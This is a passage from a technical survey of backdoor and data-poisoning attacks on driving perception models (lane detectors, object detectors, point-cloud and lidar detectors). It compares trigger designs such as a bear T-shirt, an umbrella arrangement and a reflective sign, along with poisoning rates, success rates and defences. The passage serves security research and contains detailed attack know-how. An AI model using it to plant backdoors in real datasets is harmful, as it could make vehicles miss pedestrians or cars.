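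An attacker can also poison the driving records that engineers use to tune the steering controller, without tampering with the lane detector. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues did this in *BADControl*, using patches on the road as the trigger, and the victim vehicle ended up 62 percent in the opposing lane.

Liao and colleagues probably measured their real-road success rates on models with 10 percent of the training images poisoned, since that was their standard setting. Han and colleagues poisoned a smaller share of the data and tested the attack on real vehicles, but didn't report how often it worked. Neither paper therefore gives a real-road success rate for a lane-detection backdoor planted by poisoning less than 3 percent of the data.

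## Object detection attacks that hide or relabel objects

The traffic-cone experiments did not establish how often a real object triggers a backdoor in front of a real camera, but there is better evidence for object detectors. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) trained detectors to overlook anyone wearing a particular T-shirt, then filmed 19 videos to test them. In most scenes, three of the four detectors missed the wearer in nearly every frame.

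Grosse and colleagues listed this attack among their low-budget exceptions, but its poisoned images make up slightly more than 3 percent of the training data. Most other attacks on object detectors poison 5 to 70 percent. A comparison from January 2026 concluded that poisoning the data isn't enough to make objects disappear.

### How false boxes produce each effect

A detector considers a large number of candidate boxes in every image. During training, candidates that overlap a labelled object well enough learn that object's class, and the rest learn "background". The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union:

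IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

If a predicted box is the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width, its IoU with the true box is 0.5, the usual minimum for a correct detection.

An attacker who can edit the annotations can use these rules to plant errors. Chan and colleagues did so with a small chessboard pattern as the trigger:

- To hide an object, they put the trigger on it and deleted its box. The network then learns that a person with the trigger is background.
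- To change an object's class, they put the trigger on it, kept the box and replaced the class name. In another version, a single trigger in the corner of the image changes the class of every object.
- To invent an object, they put the trigger at a random spot and drew a box around it with the name of the target class.

Making a detector report an object that isn't there is the easiest of these attacks, because the network only has to recognise the trigger. To hide a person, the trigger has to override features that the network has learned from clean images to associate with people. When Chan and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the training images, attacks that added nonexistent people succeeded 95 to 98 percent of the time. Attacks that hid real people succeeded only 55 to 80 percent of the time, even with 20 percent of the images poisoned.

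Two of these effects are possible with correct annotations. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, scattered triggers over empty parts of the training images, so the detector learned to associate the trigger with background. It then treats an object that carries the trigger as background. To make the detector detect objects that aren't there, they put the trigger in the middle of real objects of the target class. They report more than 92 percent success with 5 percent of the images poisoned.

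### Rates counted in images and in objects

The share of training data an attack alters depends on whether images or objects are counted. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) changed labels in 1.5 percent of the training images in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes (1,779 of 118,287). Those images contain 3,645 pairs of objects that fit the attack, about two per image. COCO images have around seven labelled objects on average, so changing one label per pair would alter only about 0.4 percent of all labelled objects in the training set.

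Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, measured the poisoning rate by objects rather than images. They poisoned 5 percent of the objects, chosen at random. An image with seven objects has a 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent, chance of containing no poisoned objects, so the attack alters up to about 30 percent of the images.

The second attack's published poisoning rate is about three times the first's, but it poisons about 11 times as many objects and up to 20 times as many images, so a developer who checks images at random would find it much sooner.

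A poisoning rate can also look small because the target class is rare. An attacker who wants to hide sheep can poison only images that contain sheep. When Chan and colleagues tried this with 1 percent of the images poisoned, 37 percent of the triggered sheep disappeared, compared with 4.7 percent for a clean model. They attribute the weak result to how few sheep the data contained. The poisoned share of those sheep was presumably well above 1 percent.

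### People who disappear when they wear a T-shirt

The trigger in Ma and colleagues' attack is a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which they bought online for about $3.50. They wanted the backdoor to activate only when the colour and the bear appear together, so the poisoned images also had to include people in shirts that should not trigger it.

They filmed three volunteers, indoors and outdoors, wearing the blue shirt and black and yellow versions with the same bear. They cut the videos into still images and drew a box around every person except the one in blue.

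This produced 502 images, which they added to 14,041 from VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes. They describe the addition as about 3 percent, but it is 3.5 percent of the combined set. Another 50 images, added later, bring it to 3.8 percent. Grosse and colleagues used the attack to illustrate a limit that it slightly exceeds.

Three of the four detectors, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet, are one-stage, meaning they go from image to boxes in a single step. The table shows the share of frames in which each of these three failed to detect the wearer.

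| Scene | Videos | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, up to 2 metres away | 3 | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor with backlight, up to 5 metres | 1 | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Camera moving around a standing person | 1 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Outdoors, up to 7 metres | 5 | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Car-park entrance, up to 8 metres | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basketball court with over 10 people | 3 | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
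| Crowded canteen | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the nineteenth video, people walked away from the camera with the bear out of sight, and the detectors found them. In another test, five students took turns wearing the blue shirt while the others wore the same design in other colours. The detectors missed only the student in blue. Accuracy on clean VOC images did not drop, so a routine test would not have revealed the backdoor.

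These are good results, but the 11,800 frames come from 19 short clips. The clips were filmed at 60 frames a second, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and every clip uses the same shirt design. The number of independent tests is therefore much closer to 19 than to 11,800.

The last 50 poisoned images also inflate the results, because they show poor lighting and longer distances, the conditions in which the backdoor had been weakest. Adding them raised YOLOv3's average success on the same test videos from 86 to 98 percent, and its success on one basketball-court video from 58 to 100 percent. An attacker who knows where the cameras are could prepare in the same way, but others should expect results closer to the earlier figures.

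### Why the T-shirt failed on Faster R-CNN

The fourth detector, Faster R-CNN, works in two stages, first proposing regions that may contain an object and then classifying each one. When trained on the same poisoned data, it failed to detect the wearer in only 14 percent of frames on average. The failure rate was 89 and 81 percent in two car-park videos, and averaged about 4 percent across the other 14 videos that showed the trigger.

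Ma and colleagues blame the training of the detector's first stage, which uses only a small random sample of background regions from each image. A person without a bounding box counts as background, but the sample seldom includes that person, so the network is rarely trained to treat the person as background.

They got around this by changing the training process. They added a loss that made the features of the person wearing the trigger match those of the same picture with the person painted over in grey, and they forced the detector's first stage to use the wearer as an example of background. The attack then succeeded 94 percent of the time on average. An attacker who can only poison the data couldn't make either change.

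### Limited access or the attacker's own choice

Ma and colleagues mainly consider an attacker whom the victim has hired to train the detector. They also test one who publishes a backdoored model for others to fine-tune. Neither attacker needs to keep the poisoning rate as low as 3.8 percent. That rate reflects how many images the researchers filmed and annotated by hand, and it doesn't indicate what rate an outsider could achieve.

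The experiments on the one-stage detectors are still relevant to attackers who don't control training, such as a supplier of annotated photographs, because the researchers only added data and otherwise trained normally. Ma and colleagues discuss such an attacker but don't run a separate test. They also fine-tuned existing models, which they assume works as well for this purpose as training from scratch.

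This attack requires some control over the annotations. If the attacker only posted photographs online, the developer's annotators would draw a box around the person in blue. A missing box is a visible error, but Luo and colleagues point out that annotators often overlook objects in crowded images.

For the second scenario, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored CenterNet on clean images and added two classes, elephants and stop signs. The attack's average success rate fell from 99 to 79 percent, with rates for individual videos ranging from 53 to 100 percent.

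Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning seems to depend on what it makes the detector do. Chan and colleagues poisoned models on COCO and then fine-tuned them on clean VOC images. Invented objects still appeared 92 to 94 percent of the time, and people still disappeared 51 to 63 percent of the time, but class changes worked only 14 to 18 percent of the time. They suggest that class changes worked less often because the two datasets define some classes differently. "TV" in VOC includes computer monitors, for example, so a trigger trained to override one set of features may fail against another.

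### An umbrella as the trigger

Zhao and colleagues poisoned less data than Ma and colleagues and didn't alter or add any images. Their trigger is an arrangement of two ordinary objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead. The top of the person's bounding box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the person's left and right edges must lie within the umbrella's width.

The attacker searches the existing annotations for every pair that fits this rule. In each pair, the attacker either changes the "person" label to "stop sign" or deletes the person's box.

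Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on the result and tested them on nine videos. In six videos with varied light, distance and viewing angle, average success was 98.8 to 99.7 percent for both effects. In the other three, where people moved the umbrella around, it was 95 to 98 percent. People near an umbrella but not properly under it also triggered the backdoor, in 0.5 to 3.9 percent of frames on average.

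They then varied the number of poisoned images and found that attack success levelled off above a poisoning rate of 0.9 percent, or about 1,065 images. They measured this on YOLOv3 with one video, and only for attacks that change an object's class. All their results for attacks that make people disappear used a poisoning rate of 1.5 percent.

Despite the low rate, this attacker has to be able to search and edit the annotations of the whole dataset, as a company hired to label it could. The rate is low because few pictures show someone under an umbrella. Relabelling all of them helps the attack because it leaves no clean counterexamples. If the chosen arrangement were too rare, the attacker would have to pick another, since they cannot add images in this scenario.

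Any pedestrian with an umbrella also activates the backdoor, so the detector would fail on an ordinary rainy street. Average accuracy on COCO's validation images fell by less than one percentage point, but a developer who tested the model on pictures of people with umbrellas would soon notice something wrong.

### Attacks with larger budgets

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) designed the *DETOUR* attack to work wherever the trigger appears in the picture. They photographed a mug from many angles, then pasted it into training images at various sizes and positions. They compared it with an ordinary patch that always appeared in the top-left corner during training. With the patch in that corner, objects disappeared 97 percent of the time. When they moved the patch across the rest of the image, the average fell to 16 percent, compared with 91 percent for the mug.

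In this experiment, the attacker publishes the finished model and controls all of the training, so the share of images poisoned doesn't matter much. Making the detector miss objects took poisoning 70 percent of the images, which is above this report's 3 percent limit, but the results show that a high success rate at one position can be a poor predictor of the rates at others.

The table lists the main published rates. For Luo and colleagues, the last column gives the drop in average precision, a combined measure of missed objects and wrong boxes.

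| Attack | Effect | Poisoning rate | Counted in | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Person changes class or disappears | 1.5% | Images | 95–100% success |
| Ma and colleagues | Person disappears | 3.8% | Images | 98–99% on one-stage detectors |
| Cheng and colleagues | Object disappears or appears, annotations correct | 5% | Images | Over 92% success |
| Luo and colleagues | Any object disappears | 5% | Objects | Drop of 33–39 points |
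| Chan and colleagues | Object appears | 10% | Images | 95–98% success |
| Chan and colleagues | Person disappears | 20% | Images | 55–80% success |
| Chan and colleagues | Marked object changes class | 30% | Images | 59–88% success |
| Liu and colleagues | Objects change class | 30% | Images | 83–85% success |
| Liu and colleagues | Objects disappear | 70% | Images | 98–100% success |

The table doesn't show how much poison each effect needs, because most of these researchers picked a rate that worked and didn't look for the smallest one. Attacks that keep the annotations correct are the most relevant to outsiders who can't edit labels, and their published rate is 5 percent.

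### The case that poisoning isn't enough

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) retested several earlier attacks under the same conditions and found most of them much weaker than their original papers suggest. They used COCO and a dataset of traffic signs, with a small blue square as the trigger. On the signs, the square was a tenth as wide as the sign's shorter side, with a minimum of 4 pixels and a maximum of 24. They trained some models with the square in a fixed place on each sign and others with it in random places.

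To test hiding attacks, the researchers put the trigger on one object at a time and counted how often the detector no longer found that object. To test relabeling attacks, they counted how often the detector reported the attacker's class and how often it still reported the true one. The second count matters because a detector can draw two boxes with different labels around the same sign, which earlier papers had counted as a successful attack.

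The next table shows their traffic-sign results for attacks that only poison data. The hiding attack deletes the bounding boxes of triggered signs, and the class-change attack comes from Chan and colleagues.

| Detector | Hidden, fixed positions | Hidden, random positions | Attacker's class reported, random positions | True class still reported, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59% | 28% | 85% | 67% |
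| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 4% | 94% | 98% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 17% | 93% | 8% |
| DINO | 94% | 87% | 83% | 14% |

On Faster R-CNN, the poisoned model nearly always reported the true class along with the false one (last column), although class changes appear successful on every detector in the other columns.

Dunnett and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each detector learns. DINO and YOLOv5 assign one prediction to each object during training, so a false label has its full effect on that prediction. FCOS and Faster R-CNN spread each object over several overlapping predictions, and some of them keep the true class. Hiding objects is harder on all four detectors because background regions vastly outnumber objects, which dilutes the effect of the few the attacker poisoned.

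Their own attack, BadDet+, adds a penalty to the training loss. For every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object, it adds

−ln[1 − σ(z − τ)]

where z is the score for the object's true class, τ is a threshold, and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. If z is far below the threshold, the penalty is almost zero. If z is 5 above it, the penalty is about 5. Training therefore pushes down the true class whenever the trigger is present, and the ordinary loss then leads the model to the attacker's class or to background.

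BadDet+ hid between 84 and 92 percent of the signs, depending on the detector, when half of the images were poisoned and the trigger appeared in random places. On photographs of real signs with physical triggers, it hid between 62 and 77 percent. In those photographs, box deletion alone hid 72 percent on DINO and 20 percent or less on the other detectors.

Dunnett and colleagues also raised the poisoning rates of the earlier attacks, but this either didn't help enough or damaged clean accuracy. They conclude that an attacker has to interfere with training to make objects disappear, and that poisoning can change an object's class only on DINO and YOLOv5, and only at rates above 50 percent.

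The first conclusion is too strong for their own data. With the trigger in random places, deleting bounding boxes hid 87 percent of signs from DINO and lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points. On COCO, it hid 97 percent of objects from DINO, but clean accuracy fell by 12 points, which a developer would notice.

They also wrongly claim that all earlier attacks used a single trigger position. Chan and colleagues had tried random positions within the object's box, and success stayed at 88 percent for class changes and 68 percent for hiding. Those tests used high poisoning rates and Faster R-CNN, the detector on which box deletion hid only 4 percent of the traffic signs in the retest.

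The dataset and the target may explain part of that gap. Chan and colleagues aimed to hide only people, in everyday photographs, while the later attack had to hide any sign. When Dunnett and colleagues tried box deletion on COCO's everyday scenes, it hid 40 percent of objects from Faster R-CNN, about ten times the share of signs it hid.

### Whether the low-rate results survive

*BadDet+* partly supports Ma and colleagues' findings on Faster R-CNN. Poisoning alone rarely hid traffic signs from that detector, much as it had failed with the T-shirt, but on COCO it hid 38 to 62 percent of objects, depending on the attack. Both teams achieved high success rates once they changed the training. Their results appear to conflict on one-stage detectors, where the T-shirt and the umbrella worked almost every time at poisoning rates below 4 percent.

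The triggers are probably the main reason. A blue square a tenth as wide as a traffic sign covers about 1 percent of it, while a T-shirt covers much of a person's body and an umbrella is wider than the person under it. The clothing and umbrella triggers also don't appear at random positions, because a shirt is always on the torso and an umbrella is held overhead. The drop from 65 to 17 percent on YOLOv5 therefore matters more for attacks that use stickers than for those that use clothing.

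The detectors also differ. Dunnett and colleagues didn't test YOLOv3, YOLOv4, YOLOv8 or CenterNet, and their results vary too much between designs to assume that their YOLOv5 results apply to those detectors. The low-rate attacks also hide only people, which is an easier rule to learn than hiding every kind of object.

Some of the earlier attacks looked more effective than they were because of the metric used. Luo and colleagues measured average precision, which also falls when a detector draws extra boxes. In the retest on COCO, their attack cut Faster R-CNN's average precision on triggered images to about 4 percent, even though the detector still found 56 percent of the triggered objects. The T-shirt and umbrella experiments don't have this problem because they counted the frames in which the detector missed the person. The umbrella results for class changes might have it, because Zhao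 and colleagues do not say how often the detector still reported "person" alongside "stop sign".

Changing the trigger's size also weakened the attack with correct annotations. Dunnett and colleagues measured 51 to 62 percent success for it on COCO when the trigger kept the size it had in training. When they scaled the trigger to each object, success fell to 32 to 38 percent. Training with triggers of random sizes raised success to 55 to 80 percent, below the 92 percent that Cheng and colleagues report, though partly on other detectors.

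Too little poisoned data doesn't explain these failures. Dunnett and colleagues say they used each attack's original poisoning rate, but they list 25 percent for the attack by Luo and colleagues, who reported using 5 percent. If Dunnett and colleagues did use 25 percent, the attack failed on most detectors at five times its original rate.

Dataset size could still matter at the lowest rates. Fifty images are about 2 percent of the traffic-sign training set, which implies a total of around 2,500, so poisoning 1 percent means changing only about 25 signs. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' 1.5 percent of COCO amounted to 3,645 examples of a person under an umbrella. Even BadDet+, which has full control over training, grew steadily stronger on the signs as the poisoning rate rose from 1 to 30 percent.

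## Point clouds, from shape classifiers to lidar detectors

In *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor by adding 15 poisoned shapes to a training set of 8,843, a poisoning rate of 0.17 percent. Their attack is the last of the low-poison exceptions that Grosse and colleagues listed, and unlike the T-shirt attack, it stays well below 3 percent. Most later attacks on shape classifiers used more poison. For detectors that read whole lidar scans, a 2026 attack reportedly succeeded at 0.5 percent, but its developers have not yet tried it with a real object.

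### Why image triggers do not carry over

A patch trigger replaces particular pixels, but the points in a cloud have no grid or fixed order, so there is no bottom-right corner to overwrite. An attacker can instead add, move or delete points. Moving or deleting points depends on which ones a shape already has, which makes it hard to give every shape the same trigger, so Xiang and colleagues chose to add points.

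Two routine steps can remove the points an attacker adds. Classifiers usually work on a random sample of the points, for example 1,024 of the 2,048 in each shape of ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 classes. Developers may also filter out outliers, which are points unusually far from their neighbours.

The networks also read their input differently. PointNet, the basis of many later designs, computes a list of features h(x) for each point separately and then keeps only the largest value of each feature:

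g(X) = max over points x in X of h(x)

A point that supplies none of these maxima has no effect on the output. Those that do are called critical points, and a trigger works only if some of its points are among them. Xiang and colleagues checked one example from each of their 36 attacks on PointNet and found trigger points among the critical points every time.

Critical points differ between networks, which makes it harder for attackers to fool a trained classifier by adding points to its input. Points that Xiang and colleagues designed on a surrogate network fooled the later networks PointNet++ and DGCNN at most 45 percent of the time. A backdoor attacker has an easier task because the network learns to respond to the trigger during the victim's own training.

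### A small cluster in the right place

The attacker in this scenario is one of many contributors to a public dataset. They know nothing about the victim's classifier and never see the clean training data, but they have 1,000 shapes of their own. They add a cluster of 32 points to shapes from one source class and label those shapes as a target class. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian carrying a ball who is classified as a car.

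The attacker first trains a surrogate PointNet on those 1,000 shapes and uses it to choose the position c of the cluster:

minimise over c: average distance from c to the source-class shapes

subject to: average p(t | X ∪ {c}) ≥ ε₀ + ε

Here p is the surrogate's probability for target class t after the attacker adds one point at c, and ε₀ is the average without that point. Xiang and colleagues set ε to 0.02, so the point only has to raise the target-class probability slightly. A larger ε makes the backdoor easier to learn but moves the cluster away from the object, so the object's bounding box might not include it.

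The attacker then chooses the cluster's local shape. If the points lie on a small sphere, the attacker sets its radius so that the typical distance from each point to its four nearest neighbours matches that of the object. A filter based on unusual density should then be unable to distinguish the cluster from the rest of the surface.

Xiang and colleagues tested nine pairs of source and target classes with four cluster shapes. Seven pairs came from ModelNet40 and two from KITTI, a driving dataset. They cut individual vehicles and people out of the KITTI scans, so the poisoning rate there is a percentage of objects, not scans. For KITTI, they added 30 poisoned clouds to 1,800, which is 1.6 percent of the training set and about 3 percent of the target class. The table gives the range of average success rates across the four cluster shapes.

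| Victim | ModelNet40, 0.17% poisoned | KITTI objects, 1.6% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 94–96% | 91–94% |
| PointNet++ | 94–97% | 89–96% |
| DGCNN | 93–96% | 93–97% |

Every attack succeeded at least 87 percent of the time, and clean accuracy never dropped by much more than one percentage point. When Xiang and colleagues poisoned only 8 clouds, or 0.09 percent of ModelNet40, attacks on the three class pairs they tried still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

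These rates apply only to shapes from the source class, and attacking one class is easier than attacking every class at once. Some rates are also based on few test shapes. For example, the traffic cone results move in steps of 5 percentage points, which suggests a test set of about 20 cones.

Choosing the position mainly makes the attack reliable. Another 50 attacks placed the cluster at random positions the same distance away. The best of these reached 91 percent, compared with 94 percent for the chosen position, but some did badly. The cluster's exact shape hardly affected how well the network learned the backdoor.

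The cluster's shape mattered a great deal once Xiang and colleagues ran an outlier filter on the test clouds. A sphere with an unadjusted radius then succeeded between 2 and 63 percent of the time against PointNet on ModelNet40, while clusters with matched density still succeeded at least 80 percent of the time on all three networks. All the clusters were digital, including those in the KITTI clouds, so the experiments don't show what a lidar would record from a real ball.

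### Triggers that change the whole shape

In *PointBA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested two triggers that work on shapes of any class: a small ball beside the object and a 10-degree turn of the object about its vertical axis. With false labels on 5 percent of the clouds, the ball succeeded 97 to 100 percent of the time across four classifiers and three datasets, and the turn succeeded 93 to 100 percent of the time.

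Their clean-label version poisons only shapes of the target class. It turns each shape by up to 25 degrees, choosing the angle that makes its features least like those of its class, and then adds the ball. The turn is meant to make the object itself harder to recognise, as in the label-consistent attack on images. On PointNet++ and ModelNet10, a ten-class subset of ModelNet40, the attack succeeded 54 percent of the time. The success rate was 40 percent with random turns and 24 percent with the ball alone.

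That 54 percent came from poisoning half of the tables, or 4.9 percent of the training set. Raising the rate to 7 percent brought almost no improvement. But some of the same experiments fall under 3 percent, because Li and colleagues always poisoned half of the target class and many classes are small. Bathtubs make up 2.7 percent of ModelNet10, so poisoning half of them altered about 1.3 percent of the training set, and the attack succeeded 23 percent of the time. With desks, dressers or nightstands as the target, the poisoned half was 2.5 percent of the training set, and the attack succeeded 44 to 60 percent of the time. In ModelNet40 the target was "toilet", and the attack succeeded 51 to 66 percent of the time. If both collections contain the same toilets, half of them come to about 1.7 percent of ModelNet40. Clean-label attacks can therefore work at these budgets, but much less reliably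 than attacks that use false labels.

A turn is easy to undo, so Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, bend the shape instead. Their attack, IRBA, picks 16 anchor points spread over the surface. It calculates where each point x would go if the whole shape were rotated and enlarged around anchor j, written Tⱼ(x), and blends the 16 results:

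new x = Σⱼ Kⱼ(x) Tⱼ(x) / Σⱼ Kⱼ(x)

The weight Kⱼ(x) is larger for nearby anchors, so different parts of the object bend by different amounts. Twenty people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a shape had been altered. Shapes with the ball averaged 4.8 to 4.9, depending on the dataset, and shapes altered by IRBA averaged 1.4 to 2.4.

IRBA succeeded 91 to 99 percent of the time, but with 10 percent of the point clouds poisoned. Its success rate kept rising until about 8 percent were poisoned, so it is not a low-poisoning-rate attack as published.

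*Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (Ning, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes SRBA, an attack that leaves the object's shape unchanged. Many point clouds carry extra numbers for each point, such as the direction the surface faces or how brightly it reflected the laser. SRBA adds the same shift to these numbers at many points across the object. At a 5 percent poisoning rate, it succeeded at least 94 percent of the time on six classifiers and three datasets. On PointNet, it became effective at around 2 percent.

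This trigger can't affect a classifier that uses only the points' positions. If the classifier also uses surface directions, a developer could probably erase the trigger by recalculating them from the positions. This wouldn't work for reflected brightness, which is measured and can't be recalculated.

### One sphere for each target

*STONE* (Shan, Lian and Wang, 2025) again uses a ball as the trigger, but with several target classes, and the ball's position selects among them. For example, a ball in one corner of the space around the object selects "girl", and one in the opposite corner selects "table". A second version uses a pair of balls to identify each target.

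Shan and colleagues poisoned 98 clouds in ModelNet40, about 25 for each of four targets, for a total rate of 1 percent. At that rate, average success across three classifiers and three datasets was 94 to 99 percent with one sphere and 99 to 100 percent with two. At a total rate of 0.3 percent, or about 30 clouds in ModelNet40, PointNet's average success still exceeded 50 percent in the hardest setting and reached 90 percent in some others. With a single target, poisoning 1 percent of the clouds gave essentially complete success, so the 5 percent that Li and colleagues used for the ball was far more than necessary.

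The scheme works only if the network can tell the positions apart. Shan and colleagues trained PointNet with the sphere in one place and then moved it. Success fell to about 5 percent when the sphere was 0.26 away, in a space one unit wide. They also used a simplified model of the network to derive an exponential decline in success with distance. The derivation assumes that moving the sphere changes the features in proportion to the distance, so the experiment is the better evidence.

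### Which triggers survive cleaning and rotation

The next table compares the attacks on classifiers. All the rates count whole clouds, and each cloud is one object with one label.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Success without cleaning | After outlier removal | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster, Xiang and colleagues | 0.17% or 1.6% | 87–100% | At least 80% with matched density | Not tested separately |
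| Ball, Li and colleagues | 5% | 97–100% | Results conflict | Loses under 10 points |
| 10-degree turn, Li and colleagues | 5% | 93–100% | Survives | Fails |
| Ball with correct labels, Li and colleagues | About 1.3–4.9% | 23–83% | Little loss reported | Loses under 10 points |
| Bending, Gao and colleagues | 10% | 91–99% | 73–99% with both steps | 73–99% with both steps |
| Shifted features, Ning and colleagues | 5%, effective near 2% | 94–100% | 99% on KITTI | 99% on KITTI with both steps |
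| One sphere, Shan and colleagues | 1% | 94–99% | 15–24% with a stricter filter | Not tested |
| Two spheres, Shan and colleagues | 1% | 99–100% | About 100% | Not tested |

Studies disagree widely on how well outlier removal works against the ball trigger. Li and colleagues found that it barely weakened the attack. Gao and colleagues found that it cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 17 percent on ModelNet10, and Ning and colleagues measured a drop from 99.9 percent to almost zero on KITTI.

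The number of points probably explains most of this. Li and colleagues allowed the ball up to 5 percent of the cloud, or about 50 points. The ball in Gao and colleagues' version had about 10, and their filter deleted the 100 most isolated points. The sphere experiments fit this explanation. With a sphere of about 10 points, the attack's success rate was near 100 percent when the filter deleted 8 points, but fell to between 15 and 24 percent when it deleted 10. Two spheres have about 20 points, so the same filter couldn't remove them all.

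The number of neighbours a filter examines also matters. Xiang and colleagues' filter measured the distance from each point to its two nearest neighbours, which for a trigger point are usually other trigger points. Gao and colleagues' filter used 30 neighbours. A cluster of 10 points doesn't contain that many, so the measurement includes points across the gap on the object, which makes the whole cluster look isolated. Xiang and colleagues' clusters would probably do worse against such a filter. Xiang and colleagues also applied their filter only at test time, whereas Gao and colleagues and Ning and colleagues cleaned the data during training, when the network would otherwise learn the trigger.

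Randomly rotating the training shapes can defeat a backdoor triggered by a 10-degree turn, if the rotations are large enough. When Gao and colleagues rotated the shapes by up to 10 degrees, the trigger still succeeded 98 percent of the time. Rotations of up to 20 degrees cut its success to 12 percent, because many correctly labelled shapes were then turned as far as the poisoned ones.

Shan and colleagues chose a sphere partly because it tolerates rotation, but they didn't test their own scheme on rotated shapes. A turn of roughly 25 degrees about the vertical axis would move a corner sphere by 0.26, the distance that ruined its effect. Training on rotated shapes might make the network respond to the sphere in more places, but the targets could then get mixed up, because two of the four published positions swap after half a turn.

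The bending attack holds up better, but combined preprocessing still weakens it. With all seven of Gao and colleagues' preprocessing steps, including random scaling, deletion of points and added noise, it succeeded 47.5 percent of the time on ModelNet10. Ning and colleagues poisoned half as much data and, with similar steps, measured a 22 percent success rate for bending on KITTI. Their own attack stayed above 99 percent because those steps alter the points' positions, which do not carry its trigger.

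### Removing one region at a time

*CloudFort* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a defence for someone who has a backdoored classifier but no access to its training data. It divides the space around an object into eight blocks and makes eight copies of the point cloud, each missing a different block. It does this for four ways of dividing the space. The classifier labels every copy, and a copy that has lost the trigger should get the object's true label. CloudFort uses the pattern of disagreements among the labels to infer whether there is a trigger and what the object is.

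Lan and colleagues tested this defence against the attack by Xiang and colleagues and report strong resistance with little effect on clean accuracy. That attack's trigger is a cluster of points in one place, which is the easiest case for the defence. Bending affects the whole object, and SRBA shifts points all across it, so removing one block would probably leave most of either trigger intact.

Other defences have their own drawbacks, according to Lan and colleagues. One method reconstructs the trigger from the finished model, but the developer must then find the poisoned examples and retrain. PointCRT checks whether a suspicious cloud keeps its label under various kinds of damage, but it needs clean examples for comparison. PointGuard classifies a cloud by majority vote over many small random samples of its points, which often lowers accuracy on clean clouds too much for practical use.

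### Lidar scans of real streets

A trigger for a lidar detector must show up in the lidar scan. A real object returns fewer points when it is farther away, and the strength of the reflection depends on its material.

The first attack on lidar detectors, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues in 2022, used an object such as a large ball on the roof of a car as its trigger. BadLiDet (2023) added small disturbances to the points, and BadFusion (2024) put its trigger in the camera image of a detector that combines camera and lidar data. Parsons and Li (2026) note in *MIRAGE* that all three attacks rely on false annotations and make objects disappear or change the size of their bounding boxes. BadMDA, another recent attack, leaves the annotations correct, but its attacker is a vehicle that shares data with the victim and can see inside the victim's model.

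### A sign that reflects too well

In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) chose their trigger for its material. They painted an 8-by-12-inch metal plate with titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, and disguised it as a "Baby on Board" sign for a car's rear window. The parts cost less than $10.

They rated each candidate material with the score

0.2 × mirror-like reflection + 0.8 × scattered reflection

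Scattered light gets more weight because it returns to the sensor from many angles, whereas a mirror-like surface returns light only when it faces the laser almost directly. To poison the training data, the researchers added a simulated plate to lidar scans, using fewer points at greater distances, and either shrank the car's bounding box or deleted it.

The standard poisoning rate was 15 percent of the 3,712 KITTI training scans. The rate appears to count scans, since the method is described as poisoning a subset of lidar frames. The share of cars poisoned could be much lower.

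The table shows the success rates for shrinking the box on VoxelNet, which uses only lidar, and MVX-Net, which also uses a camera.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned scans | VoxelNet | MVX-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 186 | 70% | 65% |
| 10% | about 371 | 90% | 69% |
| 15% | about 557 | 94% | 96% |

Chaturvedi and colleagues call the attack highly effective at low poisoning rates, but they tested no rate below 5 percent, and on MVX-Net most of the gain came above 10 percent. At the 15 percent rate, the attack reached 94 percent on SECOND and 90 percent on PointPillars, two other lidar detectors.

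Chaturvedi and colleagues trained on simulated signs and tested on real ones, which makes this much stronger evidence than a digital test. They recorded about 500 pairs of lidar scans and photographs outdoors, with the sign at various distances and angles, but the success rates may come from far fewer. Many of the rates, including 93.87, 95.91 and 79.59 percent, are multiples of 1/49, so the tests probably used about 49 samples. With that many samples, a measured 94 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 83 to 98 percent. The exact meaning of the figures is also uncertain, because Chaturvedi and colleagues define success for this attack as the proportion by which the box shrinks, which doesn't fit a simple count of samples.

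The paint clearly helped. On MVX-Net, the attack succeeded 96 percent of the time with the titanium dioxide sign, 78 percent with a copper one, 46 to 51 percent with paper ones and 37 percent with an aluminium one. The scoring formula had ranked aluminium second, ahead of copper and paper, so it is a poor guide beyond its first choice. Simulating the reflection in detail contributed less than the study's emphasis suggests, since training with random brightness values instead still gave a 92 percent success rate.

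The sign attack also outperformed the earlier attacks. BadLiDet reached 40 to 50 percent, and the attack by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reached 34 to 43 percent. But Chaturvedi and colleagues rebuilt both with the same flat sign, so the comparison doesn't show how well a large ball on the roof would have worked.

The attack made the car disappear 95 percent of the time on VoxelNet but only 58 percent of the time on MVX-Net. The camera image contained no trained trigger, which may have helped MVX-Net detect the car.

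### Correct boxes and a lower budget

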